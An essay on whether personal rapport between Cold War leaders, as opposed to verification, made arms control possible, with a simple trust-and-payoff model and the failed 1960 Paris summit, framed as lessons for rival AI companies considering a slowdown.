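# Personal relationships between leaders in Cold War arms control and what they suggest for rival AI companies

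## Why rivals need trust or verification to agree

In September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies called for slower development of the most capable AI models, all within nine hours on one Saturday. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the calls followed years of feuds. Several of the leaders reportedly distrust one another. After leaving Anthropic, one of the four companies, Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company justifies much of its speed by its distrust of whoever else might lead, especially OpenAI. An agreement to slow down would leave each company exposed if the others quietly carried on.

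The Cold War is the best-documented case of hostile leaders negotiating restraint. For about four decades the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons, but from the early 1960s their leaders also signed agreements limiting those weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "pacing" to mean slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting development. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that he compared such a speed limit to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent, a force large enough to make attacking it suicidal.

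Scholars disagree about how much the personal relationships between Cold War leaders mattered. Leaders who come to know each other well may be able to secure an agreement that their governments would otherwise never reach. Or agreements may depend on inspectors, satellites and treaty law, while meetings between leaders serve mostly as publicity. Rapport is ease and goodwill between two people who deal with each other. It can exist without interpersonal trust, which is one leader's expectation that a particular counterpart will not exploit a concession. For example, two leaders can enjoy each other's company even if each is convinced that the other is lying.

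### Arms control and the security dilemma

In arms control, rivals limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use, while remaining rivals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes it as a special case of regulation in which states regulate themselves, because no authority above them can punish a cheat. If one party breaks a treaty's common rules, the others have to respond themselves, with sanctions, with force, or by building the banned weapon too.

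Rivals can want restraint and still fail to achieve it. Brundage and colleagues note that states genuinely wanted limits on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas around the turn of the twentieth century, but the limits failed in wartime. Yet states have also held back from some weapons, such as neutron bombs, without a formal agreement. In their account, arms control tends to succeed when the line between banned and permitted weapons is clear, when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, when states can tell whether others comply, and when few states have to take part. None of these conditions concerns the people who negotiate, which is modest evidence against the importance of rapport. The evidence is only modest because the conditions explain why some weapons are easier to control than others, but not why a particular summit succeeded or collapsed.

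Two sides that both want restraint can still fail to agree on it. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that when no one can enforce cooperation, a policy that rewards everybody if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. He used an example from Rousseau, in which a group of hunters will eat well if all of them keep their posts around a stag. But a hunter who suspects that a companion will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too, and then the stag escapes, even if every hunter would have preferred the stag.

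The security dilemma adds to the suspicion, because steps that one side takes for its own safety look like a threat to the other. If a state builds interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, its rival has to worry that its own missiles no longer deter an attack, so it builds more. The first state then takes the new missiles as proof that it was right to be afraid. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* became a standard explanation of how states with compatible goals end up in competition or at war. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of it, describes this spiral between states that seek only security.

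Something similar can happen between companies. Zarkesh argues that a company that believes it is more careful than its competitors has an altruistic reason to stay ahead of them, and that by acting on this belief, Anthropic put more pressure on OpenAI and Google to speed up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

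### Signals and inspections

Leaders can say they have good intentions, but a leader with bad intentions would say the same thing. A costly signal is an act that a side with hostile intentions would lose too much by faking. Withdrawing troops from a border is one example, because a side that plans to attack needs them there.

Zarkesh offers a possible example from the AI industry. OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Perplexity loss measures how well a model predicts text, and AI companies guard it closely because it reveals how fast their underlying models are improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, but concedes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to favour it over its competitors. If so, OpenAI gave up less than it seemed to, and rivals should treat the disclosure as weaker evidence of goodwill.

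Verification is checking, by agreed methods, whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The two main forms in the Cold War were national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors. Satellites can count missile silos without anyone's permission to enter the country, but they cannot see inside a factory. On-site inspection sends people to the places where the restricted activity could happen. Governments long resisted it because inspectors who can look inside buildings to count missiles can also learn other secrets.

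*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compared how well these methods worked. Under some American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties, the two sides relied on satellites and presumably on spies. Under others, they also declared the number, type and location of every weapon the treaty covered, then checked each other's declarations using satellites, on-site inspections and radar tracking of missile tests. To detect banned nuclear tests, a network of about 300 stations listens for the acoustic waves of an explosion and samples the air for the particles it releases.

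Baker found that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure and caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker systems did worse. For years international inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Violations that nobody detected would not appear in this record. Still, the large difference between strong and weak systems suggests that the design of an inspection regime matters at least as much as whether one exists.

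### A small model of restraint

Ronald Reagan's slogan "trust but verify", a proverb that his adviser Suzanne Massie taught him, combines two things that simple arithmetic can separate. Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing before knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and the values for B are the same with the roles reversed.

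| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | −5 |
| **A races** | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a lead in missiles or in AI is worth. Only the order of the outcomes and the rough distances between them matter here. A prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, even racing alone, perhaps because a race is dangerous for the winner too. A fears holding back while B pulls ahead.

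Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will restrain. This is close to one common definition of trust, which Brundage and colleagues paraphrase from the social scientist Diego Gambetta: to trust people is to think it likely enough that they will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, to consider cooperating with them. If A restrains, it can expect 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 8*p* − 5. If A races, it can expect 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint pays at least as well as racing only if

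8*p* − 5 ≥ *p* + 1, that is, *p* ≥ 6/7, or about 0.86.

That is a lot of trust for enemies to have in each other. If A thinks B is 80 per cent likely to hold back, A still races, even though it would much prefer that neither side raced, because racing is worth 1.8 on average and restraint only 1.4. B makes the same calculation and may also know that A's confidence is below the threshold, which gives B a further reason to race.

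One solution is to raise *p* through rapport or signals that require a sacrifice. Suppose A starts with *p* at 0.5. A rival that intends to restrain would disclose its secrets 80 per cent of the time, and a rival that intends to race would do so 10 per cent of the time. Once A sees the disclosure, its estimate should rise to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89, which is above the threshold. But if disclosure also suits a racing rival, so that it would disclose 40 per cent of the time, the estimate reaches only two-thirds and A keeps racing. A friendly manner is easy to fake, so by this reasoning it should raise *p* less than a real sacrifice does. Evidence is needed to establish whether leaders learn anything reliable from meeting face to face.

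Verification changes the payoffs instead. If inspectors catch cheating early, A can resume its own programme before B's lead grows, and the loss from restraining alone shrinks from −5 to, say, −1. Restraint is now worth 3*p* − 1(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1. The condition becomes 4*p* − 1 ≥ *p* + 1, so the threshold falls to 2/3. The leader who was 80 per cent confident and raced without verification now restrains at the same level of confidence.

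Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4, because whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. With the loss from restraining alone back at −5, racing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice only if 8*p* − 5 ≥ 3*p* + 1, which requires *p* to be at least 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so no amount of trust is enough. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, it would get 4 by cheating and 3 by keeping its word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the earlier version, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, an assurance game.

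Reducing the loss to −1 does not help here, because 4 is still greater than 3. Verification has to cut the gain from cheating as well. If it exposes a racer early enough for the rival to respond, the racer's lead is short and worth less. If the gain falls back to 2 and the loss to −1, the threshold returns to 2/3. Baker makes the related assumption that, without effective verification, states face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with little trust. When verification is weak, a state has less to fear if it cheats, more reason to cheat before others do, and a smaller chance of being stopped in time.

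So rapport can raise *p*, verification can lower the *p* that an agreement requires, and which of them matters depends on the payoffs. A good relationship between two leaders might be enough by itself if each side would keep a bargain once it was sure the other would. It is not enough if the gain from cheating is sufficiently large, however sincere the leaders are. Much of the disagreement about the Cold War cases, and about AI, is over which of these situations the rivals were in, and the rivals themselves may not have known.

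The model covers only a single decision, so it is too pessimistic in one respect. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish cheating, provided that they can tell the two apart. If the agreement in the hard case, where racing alone is worth 4, runs for ten rounds, a cheater gets 4 instead of 3 in each round before discovery and 1 instead of 3 in each round afterwards, when both sides race. Cheating from the first round therefore leaves the cheater better off only if it stays hidden for at least seven rounds. Fast detection can therefore sustain an agreement that would fail if the choice were made only once. This deterrent weakens near the end of a fixed term, when a cheater has few rounds left to lose.

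It also leaves out much of what *p* has to cover. A leader judging whether the other side will comply has to consider their counterpart, the generals, legislature or board of directors on that side, and whoever takes over next. Trusting the counterpart gives little evidence about how the others will act. Verification doesn't entirely remove the need for trust either. Zarkesh expects that even with outside evaluators inside every AI company, there will be ambiguities and judgment calls where each company has to believe that the others are trying to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Agreeing to let inspectors in may also take some trust.

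### Four questions for each case

A warm summit followed by a treaty does not prove that warmth produced the treaty. The leaders may have got on well because their interests had already converged, or a recent crisis may have frightened both of them into signing. Four questions help to separate these explanations, and they apply to presidents and company heads alike:

1. **How did the leaders stand with each other?** Liking and trust need separate answers, and so does the question of whether either changed before the agreement or only after it.
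2. **What else pushed towards or against agreement?** Money, military advantage, domestic politics, allies and the fear left by a near-disaster all change the payoffs, whatever the leaders think of each other.
3. **How did the parties check compliance?** An agreement that held with little verification is better evidence for trust than one that held under constant inspection.
4. **What happened when the leaders left?** If an agreement rested on a personal bond, it should have weakened once one of the two was gone. If it survived successors who disliked each other, something else was holding it up.

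## What research says about trust between leaders

Negotiators tend to believe that personal relationships affect what they can agree on, yet most theories of international relations leave such relationships out. In *Roundtable XI-4*, where Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) debated this gap, Jervis wrote that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations with the other side. De Posch (2018), in a review of Marcus Holmes's *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), wrote that theorists had left relationships out because they doubted that anyone can know another leader's intentions, and because most of the evidence came from insiders' personal reflections, which are hard to generalise from. William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* also gives the sceptics' argument that leaders lie and change their minds, and that regimes change.

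Scholars disagree largely about whether a leader can reliably judge *p*, the chance that the other side will hold back, by meeting a rival. Some think so, and think that the right kind of meeting also changes the relationship. Others think that leaders can learn only from sacrifices by the rival, or that power and money decide the outcome whatever the leaders think of each other.

### Trust as a bond

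Nicholas Wheeler, a professor of international relations at the University of Birmingham, begins *Trusting Enemies* (2018) by explaining why costly signals can fail. People who have settled on an image of an enemy explain away whatever contradicts it, so they may see a rival leader's major concession as only weakness or a trick. Whether a signal counts as costly depends on the recipient. Wheeler concludes that two hostile leaders have to trust each other before they can read each other's peaceful signals correctly.

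In his theory, leaders need two things before they can form a bond. The first is "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear and that their own side's actions may have caused it. The second is an "index" of each other's trustworthiness, meaning cues that seem too closely linked to a person's real intentions to be faked. Leaders get these cues by meeting. As a bond forms, each leader comes to treat the other's security as part of his or her own interests, and to see the other as a human being and not only as the representative of a hostile state. If this goes far enough, both stop calculating the risk that the other will betray them. Wheeler calls this "trust as suspension", and it is a stronger condition than a high *p* because the leaders no longer estimate *p* at all.

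Few relationships between leaders reach that level of trust. George H. W. Bush left his 1989 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta with a good opinion of him. But Wheeler points out that in early 1990 Bush was still weighing whether he could believe Gorbachev's assurance that there would be no violence against the Baltic independence movements.

Wheeler examines three pairs of leaders:

- **Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev** formed a bond over several summits. Wheeler argues that it let them interpret each other's signals accurately and helped to end the Cold War.
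- **Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan** held two formal meetings without any bond forming, then got on at a private lunch in September 1998. They began a peace process at Lahore, which Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, destroyed by attacking India at Kargil.
- **Barack Obama and Ali Khamenei of Iran** never met. Obama reached out early in his presidency, but no trust developed.

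Only the first case ended in both bonded trust and an agreement. The Iranian case adds little, since it shows only that two leaders who did not meet did not bond. The Pakistani case is more informative because the two prime ministers came to trust each other, but a general who had no part in the relationship ended the peace process anyway. Trust between two people has to become trust between two governments, and nobody has a good theory of how that happens. Political scientists call this the aggregation problem. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a reviewer in Jervis and colleagues' roundtable, said that Wheeler had not solved it, and Wheeler agreed.

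Janice Gross Stein, the other reviewer, thought Wheeler's conditions so demanding that the argument might be "elegant but largely irrelevant". Her best counterexample is Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and publicly recognised Israel. Sadat and Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, disliked each other intensely. Yet Stein argued that most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat's intentions correctly, and after hard bargaining and much American help the two countries made a peace that has lasted for decades. Wheeler replied that Begin himself did not take the visit as evidence of peaceful intent, which is why Jimmy Carter had to mediate. If both are right, the case still suggests that a lasting agreement doesn't require a bond between leaders, since Sadat and Begin had none.

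Stein's other example is the opposite case. Donald Trump said of Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, "I do trust him", and officials in Seoul reported similar words from Kim. Their second summit, at Hanoi in February 2019, still failed, and North Korea resumed testing short-range missiles. Wheeler answered that no private records show whether either man had really stopped calculating. He also raised the possibility of "fake bonding", in which one or both leaders perform warmth to extract concessions. That is a fair point about Trump and Kim, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a warm relationship produces nothing, a defender can say the bond was never genuine. Wheeler accepts that the theory does not predict which leaders will bond.

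### Reading intentions in person

Holmes makes the more modest claim that a meeting can be useful even if no bond forms, because people can partly read each other's intentions in person. In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2013) contrasts this with the standard view that such talk isn't credible because leaders have incentives to mislead. His book covers cases from the Munich conference of 1938 to the end of the Cold War, and he argues that leaders who meet can detect hostile intentions as well as peaceful ones. He expects them to do better when the intention is specific.

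The mechanism he proposes involves mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when someone performs an action and when that person watches somebody else perform it. According to the theory, the brain infers what another person intends by simulating what they are doing, and it also registers small shifts in expression. *Does UNGA Matter?* (Patel, 2023), a review of research on in-person diplomacy, describes two experiments that supporters cite. In one, researchers used near-infrared light to record brain activity in pairs of people as they talked. Activity in the two brains became more synchronised when the partners talked face to face, but showed no significant synchronisation when they could only hear each other. In the other, people in a brain scanner watched videos of actors who picked up boxes and either reported the weight truthfully or tried to deceive. When viewers detected deception,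 brain regions associated with emotional responses and moral conflict became more active.

Neither result does much to show that leaders can read each other. Two people may be in close synchrony while one is fooling the other. The scanner study shows what happens in the brain when a person spots a lie, but not how often people spot one, and the liars were not politicians with decades of practice. Wheeler relies on some of the same research but concedes that the work on mirroring is still in its infancy, as van de Wetering (2018) notes in a review of *Trusting Enemies*. Even a leader who could read another perfectly would learn only what the other intends at the time.

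Neville Chamberlain is the hardest case for these theories. The British prime minister met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938 and came home believing that he could rely on Hitler's word. Within six months German troops were in Prague. Van de Wetering summarises two explanations in the literature: Chamberlain judged Hitler to be sincere, or he mirrored Hitler's emotions but did not follow them to their logical conclusion. Under the second explanation, people can detect intentions but may still draw the wrong conclusion, so the ability is of little use to a leader deciding whether to disarm. Wheeler says that historians fiercely debate the case. Van de Wetering reasonably replies that it is too important to Wheeler's theory for him to leave it there.

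Yarhi-Milo mainly studies what leaders find convincing. *The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) argues that leaders treat their personal impressions of a counterpart as credible evidence of sincerity, alongside costly signals. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) suggests this is because leaders pay selective attention to vivid information, and meeting a rival in person is especially vivid. Militaries and bureaucracies tend to read signals differently. A president can therefore return from a summit convinced of a rival's sincerity while the officials who track the rival's missiles are not.

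This account fits Chamberlain as easily as Reagan, which makes it more plausible than a theory in which people read each other well. It also means a leader's confidence after a meeting is weak evidence about the other leader. Hall and Yarhi-Milo themselves warned leaders to be cautious about their personal impressions.

### Why some meetings go badly

Leaders who meet may also come away bored or humiliated. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) tried to explain why some meetings create a bond and others don't, using the work of Randall Collins, a sociologist who studies everyday encounters. Collins argues that for an encounter to succeed, people have to be physically together, know who is taking part and who is not, concentrate on the same thing, and share a mood. Holmes and Wheeler argue that for enemies, concentrating on the same thing means that both leaders see that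 they are caught in a security dilemma and each knows that the other sees it. Sharing a mood, they say, means that the leaders identify with each other's interests and treat each other as human.

When all four are present, leaders feel what they usually call chemistry. Without a common focus or mood, they don't bond. One leader can also dominate the encounter, controlling the rhythm while the other follows. Some analysts read John F. Kennedy's 1961 meeting with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna this way. Collins doubts that electronic communication can create the same bond, and Holmes and Wheeler add that on a video call nobody can be sure who is listening off camera.

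Holmes and Wheeler's most detailed evidence comes from speed dating. Daniel McFarland, Dan Jurafsky and Craig Rawlings analysed 1,100 four-minute dates between men and women. Traits such as height explained a significant amount of the variation in who felt a connection, but so did the conversation. Couples were more likely to click when both focused on the woman, with the man expressing sympathy and appreciation and the woman talking about herself. This suggests that people create chemistry partly through conversation. Arms control is very different, because the daters were strangers with no history of conflict and had come hoping to like someone. Holmes and Wheeler acknowledge the differences, and knew of no study that had applied Collins's model directly to diplomacy.

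The model is also somewhat circular, because two leaders who already identify with each other's security have most of what a bond is supposed to give them. Holmes and Wheeler raise a version of this problem themselves. In 2018 Kim and Moon Jae-in, the South Korean president, spent 30 minutes alone together on a park bench. Their privacy may have helped create a bond, or it may have shown that one already existed.

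Understanding each other cannot remove a real conflict of interest between leaders. Holmes and Wheeler recall a joke attributed to the Emperor Charles V, that he and his cousin Francis I of France were in perfect accord over Milan because they both wanted it.

### Sacrifice, power and ceremony

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd gives personal rapport between leaders no role in explaining trust. He treats each state as a single actor and defines trust as the belief that the other state will return cooperation instead of exploiting it. A state that prefers to cooperate as long as its rival does can show this through costly signals, which are actions that a state intending to exploit its rival would be unlikely to take. These signals raise the rival's estimate of how likely the state is to be trustworthy.

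Some direct evidence suggests that politicians respond to such signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They tested signals that tie a leader's hands, such as a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, and ones that sink costs, such as paying to move troops. Both affected how resolute the politicians judged a leader to be. But resolve in a confrontation is different from willingness to keep an arms agreement, so the experiment supports Kydd only indirectly. Even a dramatic sacrifice can also fail to convince the leader it is mainly meant for, as Begin's reaction to Sadat shows.

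Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that beliefs about a counterpart's character matter much. They argue that the Soviet Union made concessions in the late 1980s because its economy could no longer support the rivalry, and that another general secretary would have come under the same pressure. Holmes and Wheeler accept part of this argument. They say Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta because the fall of the Berlin Wall had made a meeting urgent.

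Economic pressure does not dictate one response, which is a problem for the realist explanation. The Soviet economy was in difficulty before Gorbachev took office, and his predecessors did not respond as he did. George Breslauer and Richard Ned Lebow, whom Holmes and Wheeler quote, suggested that Reagan might have remained an anti-Soviet ideologue if he had faced a different general secretary. Nobody can test that suggestion or the claim that any Soviet leader would have had to settle.

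The sociology of trust offers a further explanation. A banknote has value because people take for granted that it does. Similarly, the participants in a summit and the people watching at home take for granted that a leader's signature commits a country. Some scholars call this "system trust" and argue that it gave the 1985 Geneva summit its political effect. Wheeler treats the private fireside talk there as a moment of bonding, but the Americans had staged even that carefully, including the fire. The public saw two states getting along, as well as two men. These scholars argue that a purely private friendship would probably have had only short-lived effects, because only the two friends would have felt any obligation.

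System trust helps explain how a personal understanding between leaders can bind people who never shared it. It is less useful for explaining why some summits succeed and others fail, since both kinds have flags, protocol and communiqués. Its proponents do not claim that it predicts individual outcomes. They present it as the background that interpersonal trust needs to have much lasting effect.

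Scholars who think trust matters disagree about how it relates to inspection. Alecsandru (2020), in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, contrasts two views. In the first, which Alecsandru describes as the dominant American approach during the Cold War, trust and inspection are substitutes, so a state that trusts its rival more needs to check less. In the second, which Alecsandru defends, states accept the exposure that inspection brings only if they already think the rival is trustworthy enough. If the second view is correct, strict inspection in a treaty does not show that trust was absent. This view is difficult to test, because successfully negotiating over inspectors may make the two sides trust each other.

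### Problems with the evidence

The Reagan-Gorbachev summits appear in almost every argument for personal diplomacy, and researchers who build a theory around a famous success will tend to find that the leaders' relationship worked. Holmes and Wheeler admit that the literature, including their own earlier work, has a positivity bias. They also point out that leaders may be more likely to meet when conditions already favor agreement.

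A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs of rival leaders, the two countries' interests have already converged. Three-quarters of those 20 pairs will reach an agreement whether or not they hold a summit, and none of the other 80 will. Suppose also that 16 of the 20 pairs hold summits, and 8 of the other 80 do. Of the 24 pairs that meet, 12 (half) reach an agreement. Of the 76 that do not meet, 3 (about 4 per cent) do. Summits seem to make agreement more than twelve times as likely, even though they have no effect in this example.

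Leaders may hold summits for reasons that have little to do with their countries' rivalry. *Cold War Tango*, a study based on a new dataset of when American and Soviet leaders sought meetings, found that their time in office and job security mattered more than strategic or economic concerns. If a leader's position at home affects both the wish for a summit and the ability to get a treaty approved, summits and treaties will tend to occur together even if nothing said at the summits affects the treaties.

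Successful negotiations may also create trust between leaders, rather than result from it. Leaders who have just negotiated successfully have good reason to feel warmly towards each other, and even more reason when they write their memoirs. Gorbachev later recalled a "spark of electric mutual trust" between himself and Reagan at Geneva, but by then he knew that their negotiations had succeeded and that the outcome reflected well on them both. Notes and transcripts from the meetings are better evidence, and Holmes and Wheeler recommend using them to trace how a relationship developed.

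Records from the time do not solve the problem of deception. A leader deceived by a charming rival and a leader reassured by an honest one might write the same diary entry on the evening after a summit. Usually only later events show which leader was deceived, and by then historians know the outcome.

### Counting summits and visits

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by including dull and unsuccessful meetings, but most measure something other than trust between rivals. Patel describes a study by Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush of 86 visits by 15 leaders from nine countries. They compared Gallup polls taken in the host country before and after each visit, and found that approval of the visiting leader rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. This is a change in public opinion, and very few members of the public had met the visitor.

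Trade studies find larger effects. Emmanuelle Lavallée and Julie Lochard examined 13,207 visits to and from France between 1977 and 2007, and found that a visit abroad by a French official was associated with an 8 per cent increase in exports. Volker Nitsch found increases of 8 to 10 per cent for state visits by French, German and American leaders between 1948 and 2003. But leaders may choose to visit places where trade is about to grow, so the visits may not have caused these increases. Similarly, Matt Malis and Alastair Smith found in 53 years of data that foreign leaders who exchanged visits with American presidents were more likely to stay in office. In their theory, however, presidents also prefer to visit leaders who look likely to last.

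Experiments can rule out that kind of selection, but their participants have much less at stake. One experiment with 80 students found no significant difference in outcomes between business negotiations held in person and those held electronically. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found more hostility and lower profits in virtual negotiations. Patel concludes that personal relationships are unlikely to be merely symbolic. That seems right for trade and public opinion, although the effects are modest. None of these results shows that rapport can get hostile states to give up weapons.

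The closest study to the Cold War question is Druckman and Wallensteen's *Summit Meetings* (2017). They compiled 104 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, and compared the number of summits each year with the number of armed conflicts in which either country was fighting. After the Cold War the two rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. During the Cold War the correlations were much weaker, from −0.02 to 0.39. The leaders met more often when their countries were at war, but the level of conflict was no lower after the summits than before them. The correlations were weaker when they compared summits with wars a year later, which they took as a hint that summits might have some delayed effect.

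These results are evidence against the idea that summits generally make the world more peaceful, but weaker evidence against Wheeler's narrower claim that a few exceptional relationships do. About four-fifths of the meetings took place after 1989, many on the margins of large international gatherings. The two powers never fought each other directly, so the wars in the data were with third parties.

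Druckman and Wallensteen also concluded that events drive summits more than personalities do. Reagan held no summits in his first term and five in his second, which fits both that conclusion and the opposite one equally well. Three Soviet leaders held power during his first term, and the five summits began only after Gorbachev had replaced the last of them.

In an earlier experiment, Druckman and Benjamin Broome found that people playing the two sides of a simulated conflict were more willing to compromise when they liked and knew each other better. Druckman and Wallensteen left to later research the question of whether real summits lead to arms control treaties. In *When Heads of Government and State (HOGS) Fly*, Matthews (2025) introduced the first global dataset of leaders' foreign visits and noted that the lack of such a dataset had held back research on how these visits affect conflict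 between states.

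## Eisenhower and Khrushchev: the failed Paris summit of 1960

The Paris summit of May 1960 collapsed before the leaders had discussed anything on the agenda, although Dwight Eisenhower, the American president, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had parted on good terms eight months earlier. One explanation is that Eisenhower betrayed Khrushchev by sending a spy plane over the Soviet Union two weeks before the summit. If so, rapport can make an agreement easier to reach but also more fragile.

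### Camp David and the test ban talks

Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959 came about partly by mistake. Eisenhower had meant to invite him only if the foreign ministers made progress on Berlin, but the official who passed on the invitation did not understand this and attached no condition. By the time Eisenhower found out, Khrushchev had accepted. State Department historians tell the story in a 1983 study, now in the Reagan Library's *Important History Pre-1987* folder.

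Berlin took up most of the two days of talks at Camp David, the president's country retreat. American, British and French troops held the western half of the city, deep inside East Germany, and in November 1958 Khrushchev had given their governments six months to accept a new arrangement. At Camp David he agreed to drop the deadline. He would not let the joint communiqué mention this, because Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, could then have claimed a victory. Instead Eisenhower announced the understanding at a press conference, and Khrushchev confirmed it after returning to Moscow. Eisenhower relied on an unwritten promise and Khrushchev kept it, which is slight evidence that the two could work together. They discussed disarmament only in general terms, and neither raised nuclear testing.

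Journalists wrote of a "spirit of Camp David", but the American participants feared it would not last because the talks had achieved so little. Khrushchev, however, praised the talks publicly when he got home. The State Department's *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60* records that in January 1960 he toasted Eisenhower with admiration and friendship and said that Soviet citizens would vote for him. Eisenhower was due to visit the Soviet Union in June.

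The most promising negotiations were over a ban on nuclear tests, which American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing in Geneva since October 1958. None of the three countries was testing while they talked. The main technical obstacle was that seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban all tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, but only underground tests that registered above magnitude 4.75. American officials equated that threshold with a bomb of about 20 kilotons, somewhat larger than the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

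In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided that all three countries also stopped smaller tests while their scientists worked on detecting them. Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreed to such a moratorium on a voluntary basis. The two sides still had to settle how long the moratorium would last, how many on-site inspections each country would have to accept every year, and who would staff the monitoring posts.

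### The U-2 and the cover story

The Central Intelligence Agency had been flying U-2 aircraft over the Soviet Union since 1956, at first too high for Soviet defences to reach. The Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident* explains that critics were accusing Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, and that the U-2 photographs were his best evidence of how many missiles it had. He personally approved the last flight, on condition that it took place no later than 1 May 1960. On that day a Soviet missile brought the aircraft down and Soviet forces captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers.

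American officials assumed that Powers was dead and said that a weather research plane had strayed across the border after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. On 5 May Khrushchev announced that Soviet forces had shot down an American aircraft, but he let the Americans commit themselves to their story by not mentioning that they had the pilot. Two days later he revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted spying.

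Khrushchev also gave Eisenhower a way out by saying publicly that the president had probably not known about the flight. He blamed the military and Allen Dulles, the CIA director. Eisenhower could have accepted this and dismissed Dulles, but that would have suggested his subordinates could risk a war without telling him. On 9 May Christian Herter, the secretary of state, said that Eisenhower had authorised the flight programme in general terms. On 11 May Eisenhower took responsibility himself and defended such flights as necessary.

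### Four conditions in Paris

Khrushchev still went to Paris. On 15 May he met the host, Charles de Gaulle, and set out his terms, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960). The United States had to acknowledge that it had violated Soviet sovereignty, condemn the flights, punish those directly responsible and withdraw its threat to continue them. Otherwise, he said, he would be discussing world problems in Paris while American planes flew over Moscow.

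When the four leaders met the next morning, Khrushchev insisted on speaking first and repeated his demands. Eisenhower replied that he had suspended the flights and would not resume them. That met one of the four demands, but he refused to apologise or to punish anyone. He had approved the mission himself, so he could hardly punish subordinates for carrying it out. Afterwards he told his advisers that Khrushchev had been "completely intransigent and insulting", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*.

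On 17 May the three Western leaders invited Khrushchev to a further session. Eisenhower added that he would take attendance as a sign that Khrushchev had dropped his conditions (*Joint Statement With President de Gaulle and Prime Minister Macmillan*). This made it harder for Khrushchev to come, and he stayed away. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting records de Gaulle's conclusion that the summit "had not even started". The Soviet government also withdrew its invitation for Eisenhower to visit in June.

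### Did betrayal wreck the summit?

The best evidence that Khrushchev felt betrayed is a conversation he had on 8 September 1960 with Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Minutes of the conversation between Comrade N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1960) is a Soviet official's record of it. Khrushchev said he had respected Eisenhower and had told the Soviet people and the whole world about their friendly talks, and that people at home had criticised him for his attitude to an "imperialist". He called it an "absolute disgrace" to prepare to visit someone while deceiving him. He claimed that the Paris meeting could have been productive without the flights.

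Ten days earlier, Khrushchev had given a group of Japanese socialists a very different account. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with Prominent Political Figure of Japan* (1960), he says that Eisenhower knew what the flights were about, and that the failure in Paris had "many positive aspects" because it exposed American policy. He told Thompson, however, that he still believed Eisenhower had not known about the flight of 1 May. Each version suited its audience, since Khrushchev wanted the socialists to turn Japan against its American alliance and also wanted to keep a line open to Washington. His remarks to Thompson are somewhat more believable because he asked the ambassador not to pass on the one about Eisenhower's ignorance, and because admitting to criticism at home did him no obvious good. But he may have expected Thompson to report it anyway.

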